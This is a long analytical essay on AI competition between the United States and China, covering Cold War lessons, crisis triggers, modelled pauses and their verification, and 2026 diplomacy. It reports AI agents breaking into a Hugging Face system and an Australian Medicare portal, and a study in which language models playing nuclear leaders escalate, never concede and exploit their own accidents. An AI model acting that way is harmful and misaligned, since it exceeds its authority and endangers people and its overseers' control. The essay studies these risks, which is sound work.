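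The naval race still influenced what happened next, because it had pushed Britain towards France and Russia. In 1912 Britain concentrated its fleet in the North Sea while France moved its own to the Mediterranean, which left the French Channel coast poorly protected. On 2 August 1914, two days before Germany invaded Belgium, the British cabinet promised to defend that coast.

A separate race on land had a more direct effect and created the commitment problem that Powell describes. Russia planned to enlarge its army by about 40% by 1917, and German generals feared they would soon be unable to win a war against Russia and France together. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, had already told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better".

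The United States and China could similarly ease their competition over frontier models and still go to war over something else. By then, years of racing might have hardened their alliances, and one country might still fear falling behind in drones or missiles.

### Why did Cold War crises become rarer after 1962?

Early in the Cold War, crises came close together. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States went to war in Korea in 1950, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft there. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and again in 1958. Also in 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that Western forces leave Berlin. American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city in October 1961. A year later, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

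Some of the most dangerous events of the Cuban crisis were ones that neither leader had ordered. On 27 October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another strayed into Soviet airspace. President John F. Kennedy chose not to retaliate for the shootdown. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

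Direct confrontations became much rarer after that, although the United States put its nuclear forces on alert during the 1973 war in the Middle East. But the arms race did not slow down, and the Soviet arsenal grew from about 3,300 nuclear warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. Shortly after the Cuban crisis, a senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American official that the United States would never be able to do that to his country again. Soviet leaders had learned to arm more heavily, as Leng's theory would suggest, but they had also become more cautious about confrontation.

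The change has several plausible causes. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and in 1963 they set up a direct communications link between their capitals. The Berlin Wall had stopped East Germans from leaving through the city, which had been the most urgent Soviet concern there. Both countries also built enough submarines and protected missiles to be sure of retaliating, so neither had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Arms control also helped, but it began in earnest only after the worst crises were over.

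The Cold War is therefore evidence that a longer race need not bring more and more crises. It is only one case, though, and the rivals had to survive 14 dangerous years before things improved, which might be longer than a slow AI takeoff would last.

### False alarms in calm years and tense ones

Accidents continued after crises became rarer. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked other sensors and found within minutes that there was no attack.

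On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for the launch of five US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Relations between the two countries were very bad at the time, as Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand*. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

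Tension makes the same warning much more dangerous because officers have more reason to believe it. Suppose a system detects a real attack 90% of the time and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If officers think the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, they should put the chance that an alarm is real at less than 0.1%. If they think the chance of an attack on the worst day of a crisis is one in 100, they should put the chance that an alarm is real at about 90%, even though the system is no less reliable that day.

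AI could improve this system by reducing false alarms. But it could also leave officers with less time to do what Petrov did, or produce a convincing analysis based on the same bad data.

### What could start a crisis between AI powers?

Taiwan is the most likely place for a confrontation between the United States and China, with or without AI. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells it arms and leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. The two countries had crises over Taiwan decades before AI chips became important.

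AI raises the stakes of a conflict over Taiwan because the island makes most of the world's most advanced chips. China could not count on capturing working factories, because they depend on foreign machines and software and a war could destroy them. China also buys many chips from Taiwan, which gives it a reason to keep the peace. But the more the United States restricts China's access to the best chips, the less China would lose if the factories stopped working, and a China that was falling behind might even benefit. The United States might see a blockade of Taiwan as an attack on its lead in AI. New chip factories at home would make it less afraid of a blockade, but perhaps also less willing to defend the island.

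Cyber intrusions could start a crisis more suddenly, because a government that finds an intruder in its networks may not know who is responsible. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young hacker in Israel.

The intruder's purpose can also be unclear, since the access needed to spy on a network can often be used to sabotage it. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, and the agencies believed the hackers were preparing for sabotage in a future conflict. If officials discovered such an intrusion during a standoff over Taiwan, they would have to decide quickly whether an attack was about to begin. Rendall and colleagues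 add that third parties could use AI to deceive either side, and that nobody has yet developed crisis procedures for advanced AI like those the superpowers worked out for nuclear weapons.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, could cause a similar incident without anyone intending it. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face attacked another American company, but in June 2026 another OpenAI agent broke into a foreign target, a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

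Australia is a close American ally, so it had little reason to suspect an attack. If the agent had entered a Chinese government portal, Chinese investigators might have found it during those three months and concluded that American intelligence had sent it. American officials who knew nothing about it would have truthfully denied responsibility, but China would have had no good reason to believe them. Communication between the two governments can also fail when they most need it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

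Most such incidents would probably pass without a crisis. The United States and China have hacked each other for years without going to war, and governments often prefer to keep an intrusion quiet. The danger is greater if an agent causes visible damage or gets into a military network while the two countries are already close to fighting.

### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Governments may also ask AI for advice during a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models would act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

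In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose their actual one. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and it informed only that model that the change was accidental.

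All 21 games involved nuclear threats or alerts. The models also used nuclear weapons often, as these shares of games show:

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

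No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of moves. When one model made a nuclear threat or strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end the Cuban Missile Crisis, so models like these might have given them poor advice.

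In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four against the other models. When there was a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons every time. Opponents that had come to expect restraint underestimated how far it would escalate. Before one of these attacks, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of backing down might hide preparations for a strike, but it still predicted a lesser move. A government that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without a deadline could misjudge how it would behave in an emergency.

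Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and some models tried to take advantage of their own. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was unpredictable, which could be useful. If governments reasoned the same way after losing control of an AI agent, they might not admit that the loss of control was a mistake.

Payne's results show much more about these models than about human leaders. No people played the same game, and there were only 21 games. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the story's, although the pattern was similar across scenarios. The instructions also shaped the reasoning. In games about a rising power and a declining one, Payne reports that the models always reasoned about acting before their chance disappeared, but Claude noted that the scenario described the opportunity as one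 that might not come again. Every game ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look like losing moves.

Payne summarises earlier studies that also found aggressive behaviour. In one, several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Another compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

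AI may not always make crises worse. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might be less prone than people to emotion and misperception. But they also cite Payne's earlier argument that AI programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Newer models may behave differently from the three Payne tested, but a government would need to test the model it planned to use, under conditions that include deadlines, accidents and misleading information.

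## Could the rivals agree to stop, and would an agreement last?

The United States and China would probably have fewer crises over AI if they agreed to stop racing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in frontier AI development. The main objection to such proposals, for which Gan cites Amodei and the AI Futures Project, is that a government that restrains its own companies may lose its lead to a foreign rival.

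To see how serious this objection is, Gan added a second country to the model of an 18-month takeoff. The follower starts six months behind and never slows down. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. The leader can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up, and if it spends that time on safety research, the chance falls to 29%. But some ways of slowing down unilaterally increase the risk. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if there is no follower. When a follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the total chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most near the end, so the follower reaches the most dangerous levels alongside it.

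A year's pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, hardly better than a year's pause by the leader alone. But a joint pause can last longer, and the chance falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish its takeoff somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

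### Why inspections can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though limits would save both sides money. They argue that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, does not fully explain this, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go wherever they like. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring side would learn of any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than without a deal.

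In practice, inspectors looking for violations also learn about the host's defences. Suppose they had to visit 50 military bases a year to have a good enough chance of catching a violation, but after 30 visits their government would know so much about those defences that it would be tempted to attack. No number of visits would then satisfy both sides. A new sensor that let inspectors do the same job in 20 visits would make a deal possible.

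Coe and Vaynman use this conflict between transparency and security to explain Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that protected him. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and inspectors could have learned how to get past his guards. American officials concluded from the obstruction that Iraq had weapons to hide.

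Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and the military one began. Inspections might have helped, but the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen.

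AI partly resembles both the warships and the aircraft. A large data centre is hard to hide and takes a long time to build, so each country could count the other's fairly well from satellites. It is much harder to see from outside what the chips are doing, and the machines that inspectors would need to examine also hold model weights, research methods and customers' data. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between inspection and secrecy to be worst when the technology being limited resembles civilian equipment and sits beside other secrets, and when the inspected state is generally secretive. China's government would therefore probably find inspections more threatening in general, while American laboratories have more advanced methods for inspectors to steal.

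### How long US-Soviet arms control took

The superpowers understood this problem early. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. For the next three decades, they mostly limited things that each could watch from a distance. Their 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

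In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear delivery systems. They sought similar limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) and reached agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which had improved enough for each side to count the other's missile silos without sending anyone in.

Satellites were less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles, which were small and could move at night on trucks. In talks between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit almost any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes.

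Negotiators solved the problem between 1985 and 1987 by settling for limited inspections. Inspectors would watch a single production site, using a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides thought this would catch enough violations, though not all. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated this whole class of land-based missiles.

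SALT I came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test and the INF Treaty 38 years after it, whereas a slow takeoff might be over in five years. AI negotiators would start with satellites and decades of arms control experience, but if they wanted to limit what happens inside data centres, their problem would be more like the INF Treaty's than SALT I's. They would need an equivalent of the missile sensor, perhaps a device that reports how much training a group of chips has done without revealing anything about the model.

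Cold War arms agreements could last for decades. SALT I's treaty on missile defences lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences the treaty banned. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Thirty years would be more than enough for a pause in AI development, but missile technology changed slowly enough for the same rules to make sense for decades, and rules for AI might become outdated sooner.

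### When would both sides keep to a pause?

Gan models an agreement in which each country pays for a shared monitoring system and then either pauses or secretly carries on. A country gets these payoffs, before paying for monitoring:

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Carry on** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan chose the payoff numbers for illustration. They combine the value of survival, the value of controlling advanced AI, and the cost of developing it. If the monitoring system detects in time that one country is cheating, the other restarts its own programme, and both get a payoff of 1.0, the same as from racing.

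A country that cheats and has a chance *q* of getting caught has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Once *q* reaches about 32%, this is no better than the 2.5 it gets by pausing, so the monitoring doesn't have to be nearly perfect. But at that level, a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time, and a cautious government might want a much higher chance of catching it.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window, the time a state has to answer a rival's secret advance, or breakout, before it becomes decisive. If *m* is the rate at which monitors discover cheating and *w* is the window in months, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Two conditions follow:

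```
enough monitoring to deter cheating:      m ≥ 0.383 / w
cheap enough for both to accept:          m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 per month
```

The first condition gives the required 32% chance of discovery. In the second condition, 1.5 is each country's gain when both pause instead of racing, and 27 is the cost of each unit of monitoring. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The agreement can begin because the window is 12 months at the start of the pause. That is how long Gan's follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped.

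### Why the response window shrinks

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power to cheat with, even though the gap between their best models stays the same. If it starts after one year, it catches up in 8.6 months, and if it starts after two, in 5.7 months. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but its burden on each country would outweigh the benefit of the pause, so both would prefer to race.

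The date depends heavily on the terms of the agreement and on technology:

| Change to Gan's example | Cooperation holds until month |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **The follower matches the leader's safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never starts |
| **The leader needs two months to restart after a discovery** | 10.9 |
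| **Computing power doubles every three months instead of six** | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes a joint pause safer, and therefore more valuable, without helping a country that cheats. The game covers only the first 31.8 months of Gan's planned 36-month pause, because after that point the pause would end before a secret programme could catch up.

In this model, the race advances only because computing power keeps growing. A cap on new chips would stop it, but would also stop companies from expanding unrelated services, and somebody would have to monitor the chip factories.

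A slower takeoff barely changes how long cooperation lasts. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, cooperation holds until month 19.1. However, a 36-month joint pause then leaves a 10.3% chance of catastrophe instead of 2.3%, so the countries would have more reason to want a pause longer than the time available.

### Closely matched rivals get less warning

The follower in Gan's main example relies mostly on copying, so it slows down as it closes in on a leader that has stopped. A follower that does its own research does not, which leaves the leader less time to respond. Gan also considers rivals who are level, where the question is how far a cheat would have to get ahead before its lead became decisive:

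| | Window at the start | Cooperation holds until month |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower six months behind, 81% of initial progress from copying** | 12 months | 18.9 |
| **Follower six months behind, 41% from copying** | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| **Follower six months behind, as much computing power as the leader, no copying** | 4.4 months | Never starts |
| **Level rivals, a six-month lead is decisive** | 6 months | Never starts |
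| **Level rivals, a 12-month lead is decisive** | 12 months | 12.4 |
| **Level rivals, an 18-month lead is decisive** | 18 months | 22.8 |

If the window is 4.4 months instead of 12, deterring a follower with equal computing power takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much at the original price. At half the price, an agreement could start, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months.

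Being evenly matched gives each side less warning, but the lower rows of the table show that an agreement lasts longer when a decisive lead is hard to get. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive even a large lead in AI, a side that cheated would have to get far ahead before its advantage mattered, and its rival would have longer to respond.

Today the United States and China look more like Gan's original pair, because American laboratories have far more computing power. If China closed that gap during a long race, an agreement would become harder to keep, which is an argument for making one early. But a pause would freeze the gap in capability, so a follower that expected to catch up in a few years might prefer to wait and negotiate then.

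Expectations about who would win have a similar effect. If a race would leave the leader with 60% of the control over advanced AI instead of half, cooperation holds for only 2.9 months, because the follower's smaller share makes pausing less valuable to it and cheating more tempting. American chip controls slow a Chinese breakout, but they could therefore also give China less reason to value a pause that keeps it behind.

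### How dangerous do governments have to think AI is?

The example assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. When Gan instead uses the takeoff model's 80%, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart such a dangerous race, and the follower knows it. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then holds until month 10.4. When the risk is 28%, the agreement fails almost immediately because the countries gain too little from it to justify the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds for 5.3 months. Both governments therefore have to fear a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they would never restart one.

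Gan's monitoring costs cover only resources. If they also included the secrets that inspections expose, the agreement would hold for less time. However, the game may be too pessimistic in treating the moment when the follower overtakes as decisive, because in the same model a leader that ignored a breakout and restarted on schedule would still finish the takeoff first. Repeated dealings between the countries could also make cooperation easier, as Gan acknowledges. But even an agreement that meets every condition only makes restraint possible, because each country would still race if it expected the other to, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

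### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, is a detailed scenario of how a US-China agreement might work. The group calls it Plan A because it describes what they think should happen, not what they predict. They expect superintelligence to arrive in 2030 without such action by the two governments.

In Gan's summary of the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They continue to develop AI until 2035, when it reaches the level of the best human experts, and then pause until 2040. Each side declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited facilities, and research is open to view.

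In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo said that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. He said the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain, and each country would regulate its own companies.

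If the agreement broke down, the rivals would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. This would deal directly with the growth in computing power that drives Gan's clock, though a cheat could still use the new chips until its rival noticed.

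Kokotajlo's project argues that a secret programme on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That seems right while the open programmes are advancing. If quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, a secret programme with 1% of the world's AI computing power would run about a tenth as fast as one with all the rest. But the open programmes would be paused from 2035 to 2040, and in those five years the secret one could make as much progress as they would make in about six months at full speed. How long Gan's agreements last also depends on whether that much progress would be decisive.

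The five-year pause is also much longer than cooperation lasts in any of Gan's main examples, though the scenario leaves six years between the agreement and the pause to make monitoring cheaper and faster.

### Objections to a negotiated pause

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Gan's model partly addresses this, since each country in it stays in the agreement only while it gains more from the pause than from racing. But Gan holds those gains fixed, while Friedman argues that they will change. For example, a new president who thought the danger exaggerated could withdraw from an agreement even if it had worked perfectly.

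Friedman also argues that the system would still require trust. Each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of its computing power, the monitoring hardware, the people who settle disputes, and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying. According to the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

Supporters of a halt acknowledge some of these drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, which includes a full example treaty, concedes that the agreement would give up America's lead, might leak sensitive information through verification, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. It argues that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

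Semafor reported that Plan A drew criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Gan's results suggest that this disagreement about the danger matters more than any detail of verification, because a government that shares the accelerationists' view has little reason to pay for inspectors. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides have to be open in principle to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

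### The September summit

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, first in Beijing in May, and AI became a larger part of the talks as the year went on. Around the time of the Beijing meeting, a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed Chinese officials during preparatory talks for a channel for reporting AI incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

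Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate lists of results, which are almost identical on AI. According to the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and would set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Xinhua adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

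The American version refers to "super intelligence (SI)" wherever the Chinese one refers to AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. Trump prefers this name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about AI that far exceeds human abilities. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's official text does not use it. Scholars at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have worked on such differences in unofficial talks on AI and security, holding 14 rounds since 2019 and producing three reports on terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS.

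Neither list includes a limit on AI development. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

The incident channel might help if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese system, as one did into an Australian government portal. Officials in Washington could tell Beijing about the break-in before it drew its own conclusions. But Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. American officials also cannot report an incident that a company has not told them about, and Beijing might not answer, just as it did not after the balloon incident in 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before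 an emergency happens.

### The Shenzhen meeting and military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he said humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes. He also described the understanding more narrowly, saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This is an American official's account of a conversation, not a joint text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump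 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The narrower version would leave most present and planned military AI untouched. Ships could still fire automatically at incoming missiles, and small drones could still choose their own targets if no one considered the attack major. An officer who approved a suggestion from a machine every ten seconds would count as involved. Even so, the understanding seems to go beyond the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had suggested building on that agreement with an official dialogue about other military uses of AI.

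Compliance would be very hard to verify. Inspectors would have to examine the software inside weapons and command systems, which is among the most sensitive information either country has, and engineers could change it after the inspectors left. For now, the understanding depends on each side's own reasons for keeping it, such as not wanting weapons that might act against orders. But a promise that both would keep anyway does little to slow an arms race, and those reasons might weaken if either country began to think that requiring human approval was making it lose.

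Meanwhile, the competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent expected the race for AI supremacy to continue under agreed rules. He said it would not affect the understanding on military AI, and that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

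Washington and Moscow set up their direct line in 1963 and agreed on their first limits on strategic arms nine years later. Plan A would have Washington and Beijing go from an incident channel to a full agreement in about three years. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the new dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits, which would save time if the two governments later wanted limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their unfinished business includes tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

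## Is a long race more dangerous than a short one?

The United States and China will probably keep racing while they negotiate. Each extra year gives them more time to reach a settlement and make their AI safer, but also more time in which they could go to war or lose control of a system.

### How yearly risks add up

If a race carries a chance *p* of catastrophic war each year, the chance of at least one such war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The figures below only illustrate the arithmetic. In the last two rows, the yearly risk changes once every five years.

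| Yearly risk | Total after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1% throughout** | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| **2% throughout** | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| **2% at first, halving every five years** | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| **2% at first, doubling every five years** | 10% | 26% | 80% |

Suppose a short race lasted months and carried a 15% risk of catastrophe overall. A 10-year race would be equally dangerous if its yearly risk were about 1.6%, and a 20-year race if its yearly risk were about 0.8%.

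We can't tell from the Cold War whether the real figure would be above or below those levels. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for the 40 years between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the fall of the Berlin Wall. The chance of this was 67% if the risk was 1% a year and 45% if it was 2%, so the outcome is unsurprising either way.

It is also unclear whether AI would raise or lower the risk of all-out war. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that, without further information, one might think AI equally likely to cut this risk tenfold or raise it tenfold. The average risk would then be about five times today's. For example, if the risk today were 0.1% a year, it would become either 0.01% or 1%, which average about 0.5%.

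The totals depend heavily on whether the rivals learn from their crises. If they learn enough to halve a 2% annual risk every five years, the 20-year total falls from 33% to about 17% and would barely rise after that. The Cold War roughly fits this pattern, since direct confrontations became rarer after 1962. But Leng found that states which failed in one crisis tended to be more coercive in the next. If that made each period more dangerous than the last, the total could approach the bottom row of the table. Rivals in an AI race may also find it harder to learn, because the systems involved in one crisis could be obsolete by the next.

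Even successful learning takes time to reduce the risk. If the risk halves every five years, more than half of the 20-year total still comes in the first five. Rivals in a five-year takeoff would go through the most dangerous period and benefit little from experience.

### State hazard and step hazard

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes between state risks, which come from being in a situation, and step risks, which come from moving to a new one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because the chance of a collision grows the longer people are exposed. A step risk generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes.

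Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this distinction to AI. A model that is already in use creates state hazard, which builds up every month. Creating a stronger model that nobody yet understands adds step hazard, which builds up with each gain in capability. The hazard in any month is:

```
hazard = [ h(F) + k(F) × speed ] × e^(−S)
```

Here *F* is the model's capability, *h* is the state hazard at that level, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. If a laboratory takes twice as long to make the same gains and learns nothing about safety, its total step hazard stays the same because the gains are the same, but its total state hazard doubles because it spends twice as long exposed. Slowing down therefore reduces total step hazard only if researchers use the extra time to raise *S*, and it increases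 total state hazard unless *S* rises enough to offset the longer exposure.

A military stand-off carries state hazard too, because it can go wrong in a month when nobody's AI has improved. Suppose a race involves ten major advances, each with a 2% risk of disaster, and each year of confrontation adds a 1% risk of war:

| | Risk per advance | Risk per year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five-year race** | 2% | 1% | 22% |
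| **20-year race, nobody learns anything** | 2% | 1% | 33% |
| **20-year race, safer advances** | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| **20-year race, safer advances and a safer confrontation** | 1% | 0.5% | 18% |

In this example, halving the risk of every advance does not make up for 15 more years of confrontation. The rivals must also get better at avoiding war, and research on controlling AI models would do little to help with that.

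Gan's scenario deals only with loss of control. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of losing control, half of it from each kind of hazard. If laboratories cut their capability research so that the takeoff lasts 30 months, and safety research achieves nothing, the risk rises to about 80%. If a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, as Gan assumes, the same delay cuts the risk to 47%, according to Gan's companion paper on racing laboratories. Gan derived the 8.3% figure from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured it.

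### When do the extra years come?

A month spent with weak AI is much less dangerous than a month spent with very powerful AI. In Gan's scenario, at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. If the pause starts after about month 13 and nobody learns anything during it, it raises the risk, because the laboratory spends the year with a more dangerous model.

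The benefit of a pause in which nothing is learned depends on the assumption that the hazard of each step is proportional to the speed of progress. A sudden burst of progress after a pause could be more dangerous than this assumption implies. Gan also considers a version in which safety research becomes more productive as models improve, but early lessons fade. In that version, the best time to start a one-year pause is about month 9.

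According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Bostrom also favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for perhaps weeks or months. During the pause, researchers would have real systems to study, and he expects them to make progress on safety rapidly at first and more slowly later.

A long race could be fairly safe if most of the extra years came before AI gave either side a dangerous military capability. It would be much more dangerous if the rivals spent those years facing each other with systems that could start a war or escape control.

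### Could racing faster be safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress often makes humanity more likely to survive. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Unless that risk falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually. If it does fall, the safest course is to get through the dangerous levels quickly. They point out that a world sent back to 1924 might be safer for a while, but would then have to live through the dangers of the past century again.

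Richer societies can also afford to give up more consumption for safety. In a later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

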